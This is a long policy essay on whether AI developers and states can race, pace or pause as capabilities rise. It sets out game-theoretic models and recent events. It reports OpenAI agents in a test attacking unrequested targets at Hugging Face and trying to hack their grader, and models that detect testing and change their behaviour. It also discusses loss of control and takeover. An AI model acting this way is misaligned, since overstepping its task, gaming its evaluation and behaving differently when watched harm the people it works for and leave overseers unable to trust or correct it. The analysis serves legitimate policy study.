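# Pausing, racing and restraint in AI development: which strategies stay feasible as capabilities rise

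## The four strategies, the capability levels and the basic games

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. The two most important states are the United States, which hosts these companies, and China, which may have the resources to compete with them. Each of these companies and states has to decide how fast to develop AI. Faster development brings income, scientific benefits and perhaps military strength sooner, but it leaves less time to find out whether a new system does what its makers intend. AI also now does a growing share of the research that produces the next system, so development partly accelerates itself.

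Much of the public argument is about what would be best for everyone. It is harder to work out what a single company or government could keep doing while its rivals make their own choices. A plan that would work very well if everyone followed it can still fail for whoever follows it first.

### Four strategies

*Racing* means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival or catch up with one, and accepting some loss of safety to do so. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the recommendation as a sign that the case for a race was gaining ground in American politics. The paper also distinguishes such a race from the older American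 aim of keeping a general technological lead over China, so competing hard in AI does not necessarily mean racing in this sense.

*Pacing* means continuing to develop AI, but passing each capability threshold only once stated safeguards are in place. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. He returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a series of checkpoints at which a developer must show evidence of specific safety properties before taking a model further or deploying it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days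 before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work. He leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency, and until they are set, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that claims to be pacing is doing so.

*Unilateral restraint* means slowing or stopping without any assurance that rivals will do the same. Anthropic took a small step of this kind in November 2026, when it delayed the pre-training (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone, and the difference gives some idea of how much delay a company thinks it can accept alone.

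A *binding halt* is an enforceable agreement between states to stop AI development above a set level. No such agreement exists. Katzke and Futerman sketch one in which the United States and China would both forgo superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all intellectual work. Each side would watch for the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project would need. The treaty would not cover most civilian AI.

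An actor can use these strategies in sequence. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) describes the course preferred by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI research would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause is serious, and negotiators would then try very hard to secure an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Companies and states also have different options. A company can delay its own training run immediately, but it cannot sign a treaty or compel a competitor, and Amodei thinks that even voluntary coordination between companies may need limited exemptions from antitrust law. A state can compel the companies in its territory, but its position toward another state is much like that of one company toward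 another.

### When a strategy is viable

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland quotes to disagree with. These are separate claims, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. Amodei says that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, which are reasons not to want a pause. He also says that authoritarian states might build it first, which is mainly a reason to think a pause would fail.

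A strategy is viable if it passes four tests. The actor must have an *incentive* to choose it, given what it expects others to do. The actor must also have the *ability* to carry it out, which takes legal authority, money and control over its own people. The strategy needs *durability*, meaning that the actor can keep to it as rivals gain ground and as governments or shareholders change. Anthropic's shares, for example, began trading in November and fell for a time below their offer price, so investors can now sell if the company postpones a product. Finally, the strategy must still achieve its *purpose*. A state that wins a race by building something it cannot control has not made itself secure, and a careful developer that pauses while a careless one overtakes it may have made the world less safe.

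Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example of how a strategy can be desirable but not viable. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control. A government that cares above all about national survival will therefore build, because 10% is the lower risk. For humanity as a whole, however, restraint is safer. If the Chinese system also carried a 10% risk of loss of control, American restraint would leave a 2% chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence, against 10% if the United States built. The example assumes that China's 20% stays fixed whatever the United States does, whereas the purpose of an agreement would be to change that probability.

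### Four levels of capability

The strategies an actor can sustain probably depend on what AI can do at the time. The capability levels below are ordered by AI's role in its own development and, at the top, by the power it confers.

| Level | What AI does | What an observer inside a laboratory or government would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists researchers | People choose, run and check the experiments. AI writes code and drafts on request. |
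| 2 | Does most research work under human direction | People set goals and review results while AI agents run most experiments. Progress outpaces the growth of staff and computing power. |
| 3 | Builds its successors without people | One model produces a better one with no human step in between. If the staff went home, improvement would continue. |
| 4 | Gives its holder decisive power over all others | The holder can defeat or disarm every rival, nuclear powers included, and no rival can catch up. |

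Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI that then speeds up the next round, can begin well before level 3. At level 3 the process is full recursive self-improvement because people no longer take part. Level 4 corresponds to what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require capability to rise too abruptly for other states to keep pace, and the new system to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. If rivals could see early that a project was heading toward such an advantage, they would have time to interfere with it.

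The ladder is a way of ordering capabilities, not a forecast. Real systems advance unevenly, so one laboratory can be at level 2 in writing software and at level 1 in deciding which questions to study. Reaching one level also does not guarantee reaching the next. If several developers reached level 3 within weeks of each other, perhaps none of them would gain decisive power. A system could also acquire the capabilities of level 4 without having a holder, because it had escaped control.

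### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

The most direct measure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, grouped them into 542 kinds of work at different levels of detail, and rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous. Claude did the rating, with a separate instance of Claude judging the degree of automation, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact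 percentage.

OpenAI makes a comparable claim. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

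A share of tasks does not measure how much faster the whole enterprise moves, so Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position on that threshold changed within three months. The policy counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have brought at the baseline rate, and it requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the difference. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The company therefore no longer holds its earlier finding that there was no sustained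 doubling due to AI, but its new position is partly a forecast.

Between those two statements, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, yet most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet". METR's main study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the later period. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain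 this, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate is uncertain. METR says the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the result falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so others must take METR's judgment largely on trust. It is fairly certain that progress on well-specified tasks sped up. It is reasonable, but less certain, to believe that progress at this one company doubled and that AI caused most of the increase.

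If the pace of progress did double, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress is the product of two inputs, computing power for training and algorithms that use it more efficiently. If each input supplies half of the growth and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that these matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold rate needs four to nine times the labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses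 that about ten times the labour is needed.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about twelve. This is close to Cotra's result but adds little support for it, because METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Cotra's result is also sensitive to the square root. If experiments depend more on computing power than on labour, the speed-up required grows well beyond ten, and a large enough requirement would be a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole doubling.

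Anthropic seems to be at the lower edge of level 2. The pace of its progress fits level 2 better than level 1, but by the company's own count, Claude leads only about a quarter of the work, and staff told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic does not seem to have reached level 3. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Amodei agrees that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention, but thinks they could become able to do so "in the near future". OpenAI's description of its intern suggests that it is in a similar position, but METR's study covered only Anthropic.

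### Three games

An actor's incentive to hold back depends on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory can represent this as a game between two players, A and B, who can each either pause or race. A *dominant strategy* is the best move for a player whatever the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only its own move. In the tables below, each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher payoffs are better.

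In the *prisoner's dilemma*, racing is dominant.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. They end up with 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paused. A promise to pause doesn't change either side's best choice unless some penalty changes the payoffs.

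The *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, differs in a single payoff. Racing alone now yields 2 instead of 5.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so both pausing and both racing are equilibria. Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they pause. Neither wants to cheat, but each may fear that the other will race. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause.

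*Chicken* is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Racing alone is again worth 5, but if both players race, each now gets their worst outcome.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B is sure to race, A should pause. If neither player randomises, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one side races and the other pauses. Each player therefore gains by convincing the other early that it will never pause.

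*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the risk of catastrophe could bring the reward for racing alone down from 5 to 2. In the essay's model, the first side to build superintelligence gains an amount W and the other side loses the same amount. But with probability q, the winner loses control of its system, causing a catastrophe in which both sides each lose D. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and if both pause, each gets zero.

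Racing against a rival that pauses is then worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is more than the zero from mutual pausing only while q is below W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. With W = 10 and D = 90, one player's payoffs on either side of the threshold are as follows.

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
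|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Trust dilemma |

As the risk of catastrophe rises, every payoff that involves a race falls, and pausing together eventually becomes better than racing alone. This is the only comparison that reverses. If a rival races, racing too is the better reply unless catastrophe is certain, because a side that pauses faces the same risk and is sure to lose the race if no catastrophe occurs.

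The formula for the switching point contains no term for how bad it is to lose. The essay correctly concludes that fear of defeat can never turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but this fear does make trust harder. At a 20% risk, a player should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold would rise to about 62%.

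Chicken does not arise in this model, because only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so a second racer adds no danger. It can arise if competition makes both sides careless. Suppose a lone racer runs a 5% risk of catastrophe, while a two-sided race carries a 20% risk. The payoff is still 5 for racing alone and −14 for pausing alone, but it is now −18 for each side when both race. A side that is sure its rival will race therefore does better by pausing and letting the rival win.

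Throughout, q is each player's own estimate of the risk, and the players' estimates may differ. If A puts the risk at 5% and B at 20%, A will race whatever B does. B would be willing to keep an agreement to pause, but it expects A to race, so it races too. Better inspections would not help, because B is right to expect A to race. An agreement would need either evidence that changed A's mind about the risk or a penalty large enough to make racing while B pauses unattractive to A.

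## The case for racing

In a trust dilemma, a state that is sure its rival will race should race too. The best-known argument for racing is that the United States is in this position, because China will build the technology whatever the United States does and an American pause would only give China the lead. Supporters of racing also argue that a large lead gives the leader time for safety work, that faster development could stabilize relations between the great powers, and that delay postpones large benefits. A person can accept any one of these arguments without the others, and each succeeds or fails for different reasons.

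### A rival will build it anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the argument for racing in his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to the reasoning set out in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), the first developer whose AI does most AI research keeps pulling further ahead, even from a small initial lead. Its AI can also design weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against a nuclear power.

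If he is right, the United States cannot accept coming second. Once an American victory was clear, however, he would offer China a deal rather than try to conquer it. China would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence, and the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. Amodei took a related position in 2024, when he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman), but he now argues for pacing.

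Other supporters of racing expect much less from winning. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, argues that America can't restrain AI, whatever the merits of doing so, because regulation would take a shared morality that Americans no longer have. He thinks the realistic course is to beat China and pray that the catastrophes are small.

An American pause would give China the lead only if China could keep advancing without drawing on American progress. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter American controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) slowed Chinese progress within weeks. If so, part of China's progress depends on America's, and an American pause would slow China too. A long enough pause would still give China the lead, but a short one might shrink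 America's lead less than advocates of racing suggest.

### The American government's position

President Trump has accepted the race argument throughout 2026, though he has sometimes agreed that AI needs controls. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Trump said that his administration was weighing controls but that the country had to stay ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*).

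In September, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Trump answered that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). According to Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), Trump and his allies regard the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

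The administration has since relied on companies to regulate themselves. At the end of September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that he called morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee to oversee this work is due to meet by 31 January 2027. None of these promises requires a company to slow down.

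In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead. To do this it must reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", so the government is less united than the president's position suggests.

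Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, but Trump's view of AI did not change. He wrote afterwards that he was fully behind "super intelligence" and that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the wealth it could bring, according to Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump*. He uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the post apparently concerned data centres, so he was not endorsing the development of AI that far exceeds people. Later in November, technical failures disrupted flights, email and banking, and the public wondered whether AI was involved. Trump said "It's life", as Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports.

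Some Democrats want much more than auditors. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile commentary for investors by Heffernan, describes a bill that would halt further training of any system already trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. The halt would last until a new federal department issued safety rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. It had received no hearing or vote by early November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

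Trump could veto such a bill. The projections Heffernan cites give Democrats 54 of 100 senators, with two seats undecided, and more than 250 of 435 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. One Republican senator, Josh Hawley, has backed a national moratorium on data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*. But much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity bills and rural land, so people who oppose a data centre nearby may not mind the AI race itself.

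Racing therefore remains the executive's policy, but it too has to be sustained. It needs money, land and electricity for years, and voters can withdraw their support. Losing that support may take time to affect the laboratories. A banker quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* expects data centres already under construction to sustain new models through 2028.

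### Whether China is racing

The argument about China would be much less urgent if China were not trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that the narrative of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). But he also calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori and colleagues).

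Rendall and colleagues largely agree with him. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not talk or act as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies. The paper compares these companies with earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats to get the policies they wanted.

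The United States does not always act as if it is racing China. It has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. The Hindustan Times column defends a similar policy that let Chinese developers use advanced chips in data centres abroad. That policy drew business away from China's chip factories and may have let American officials see what the developers were doing.

China's public behaviour is weak evidence of what it might do in secret, although a project of the necessary size would be hard to hide. Commercial competition is real. Amadori and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has made artificial general intelligence the company's main objective. The Hindustan Times column points out that there is also little sign so far that Beijing wants to manage AI jointly with Washington, and a country that chooses not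 to race can still refuse to sign a treaty.

The claim that China would build superintelligence anyway could hold even if China is not racing today, because China would only have to continue while the United States stopped. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is more relevant to how fast the United States needs to go. If China is not racing, the United States can slow down somewhat without immediately losing its lead. Rendall and colleagues add that talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

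### The Manhattan Trap

To test where the racers' premises lead, Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed. On these assumptions, a state that wants to win the race has to get past three barriers.

One barrier is war with another great power. If China believed that an American project would defeat its nuclear deterrent, it would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

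- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no rival to race against.
- The United States might hide its progress, but construction, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it.
- China might hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Espionage makes this worse. If China can steal the American model, the lead disappears, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

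Another barrier is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that their assumptions make it more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its makers if it escaped. A decisive advantage also requires an abrupt rise in capability, which would leave developers little time to find out whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked.

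The last barrier is concentration of power at home. Whoever ran the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Constitutional checks depend on other institutions being able to resist whoever breaks the rules, and a decisive advantage would remove that ability. This weakens the Hindustan Times column's argument that the 238 years of the American constitution are a reason for confidence.

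These dangers are why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. This low threshold illustrates why they conclude that imperfect inspections could be enough.

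The simplest reply from racers is to reject the first assumption. Someone who expects AI to raise economic and military strength gradually can want to lead without expecting a decisive advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist, supports this more modest view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House. He argues that AI will not make a disarming first strike reliable, because a nuclear state can use decoys and alternative delivery systems, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less to gain from winning the race.

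Racers can also doubt that China would really attack. Rendall and colleagues oppose the race, yet they share some of this doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war over a rival's computer research. The danger would grow if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. (Whether the threat of sabotage could hold both sides back is a separate question.)

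Aschenbrenner's deal is meant to prevent a last desperate attack, but China would receive the offer when it had most reason to strike, on learning that it was about to lose. It would have to rely on a promise of non-interference that the United States could soon break without consequence. An offer made earlier, while China still had bargaining power, would be easier to trust, but it would be a negotiated limit rather than a victory.

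Rendall and colleagues describe a triple risk of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Their account of war does not depend on a decisive advantage, so Fearon's objection weakens it less. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and might lead a weaker state to let AI decide on nuclear launches. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two states could enter a crisis each expecting to win. A large share of the world's advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where a Sino-American war is already feared.

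A race can also have more than two entrants. A 2020 survey found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. The least careful developer could therefore set the level of risk for everyone. Rendall and colleagues think the remedy most likely to succeed is to do safety research and share it. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state can share AI safety methods in the same way while it continues to compete.

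### Whether speed brings stability

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues for speed in the RAND collection because she thinks the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence arrives. States then know that it is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are, so each assumes the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster development would shorten the dangerous period before artificial general intelligence, and the finished technology could then help governments avoid misunderstandings, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

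Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can use test results and the scale of training runs to judge roughly how far others have progressed. A race tends to remove this visibility. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy, and even Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Kreps concedes that a state that is open while its rival is secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

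Timing is another difficulty. Kreps assumed in 2025 that artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and racing will shorten it only slightly. If Kreps is closer, racing could still leave many years of secretive competition over systems that fall just short of general intelligence. In either case, openness seems to improve stability more than speed does.

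### The cost of delay

Trump's promise of wealth is a political form of a more serious argument, that delaying AI would also delay its benefits. AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, so with each year of delay, people might die of diseases it would have cured. Rendall and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress within a decade seems likely without an agreement to slow down. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

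Suppose AI will bring the same benefit every year for the next century unless a catastrophe permanently ends those benefits. By a rough calculation, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. For someone who considers only the next 20 years, the reduction would have to exceed five points. These thresholds include only the loss of future benefits, and counting the deaths in a catastrophe as well would strengthen the case for delay.

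The argument that delay would deprive people of AI's benefits is stronger against stopping all AI development than against forgoing superintelligence, because less powerful systems could provide many of those benefits. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a race may draw resources away from civilian uses such as medical research.

### A lead as a safety budget

Aschenbrenner also has an argument for people who are worried about AI. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it, if necessary, to get safety right. If it is six months ahead when further progress becomes dangerous, it can use up to six months for safety work and still be first, whereas a developer with a one-week lead can hardly pause at all.

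This is probably the best argument for staying ahead, because it connects speed now with caution later. But building the lead can itself cost safety. Brundage observes that AI companies used to hold models back for many months in some cases, while by 2025 they typically reported days or weeks of external testing. Better procedures explain part of the change, but he thinks competition explains some of it too, because companies kept releasing models with problems that they knew of or could easily have found. He also doubts that companies can stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a theft could use up the whole budget at once. (How large leads are in practice, and how long they last, is a matter for separate evidence.)

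Even a secure lead makes AI safer only if the developer holding it can recognise when danger is near. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in November that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027 and might outpace researchers' ability to monitor it (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Rendall and colleagues note that advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. If a developer with a six-month lead spends four months making its system more powerful before it recognises the danger, it has two months left.

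The leader must then slow down, just when its newest system is most valuable and its rival may be closer than the leader thinks. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the government would care enough about safety to do this, and they find little such concern in the Trump administration. If the government will not slow down, a longer lead leaves the safety work undone and brings the dangerous system sooner.

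## The case for steady progress tied to safety thresholds

A lead gives a developer time for safety work only if the developer slows down at the right moment, which is also when it has the most to lose by doing so. A threshold rule is meant to settle in advance when to slow down. The developer names the capabilities that would be dangerous and tests each new model for them. If it finds one, it stops development until the promised safeguards exist. This should sacrifice much less progress than a halt, because work continues unless a test finds a dangerous capability.

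### How a threshold rule works

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a rule of this kind that the company wrote for itself. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI names the capabilities it will track: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo.
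2. It sets two levels. At "High", a model could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective. At "Critical", it could open up ways that did not exist before.
3. It tests new models with automated evaluations, which can keep up with frequent releases, and adds slower studies by experts.
4. It applies the safeguards that go with the level. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do serious damage before anyone outside the company has used it.
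5. A group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and advises the company's leadership, which decides.

OpenAI went from the High level to the Critical level in cybersecurity in about seven months. It first treated a launch as High in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and Reuters reported both steps in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, and it began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers gets the full abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI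 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

The rule therefore changed who could use Astra and for what, but it did not stop OpenAI from building it. OpenAI also tightened its controls when it already had a model to work on, although safeguards for a Critical model are supposed to cover development.

The framework also says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's. In effect, OpenAI is promising to hold back for as long as others do, as a player in a trust dilemma would, and a company can hardly promise much more in a rule it writes for itself.

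### What Amodei wants from a slowdown

Amodei's plan would apply such rules to everyone at the frontier. In September he gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents, in the intrusion at Hugging Face, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

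Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause came too early because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment, the work of making models act as their makers intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the other uses he has in mind: more careful day-to-day operations, longer testing, and research into what happens inside a model.

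In July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that its signers and opponents disagree less than they think. The opponents want AI to go fast, but the speed they picture is not very fast by the standards of AI that improves itself. Most signers would be content with at least that speed and want to avoid something far faster. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Pacing in this sense is easy to support, but the letter's supporters could still disagree about every speed in between.

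### The law Amodei proposes

The essay of 30 November is more specific. Amodei wants a law that covers only companies at or near the frontier, and he builds it on five principles, which Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as at release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
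- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a risk was unacceptable, regulators could block the model's release, its internal use or its training.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
- The law would impose the 60- to 90-day wait before a much more capable model may help to improve the next ones, and a qualified agency could extend it.
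- Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that had passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

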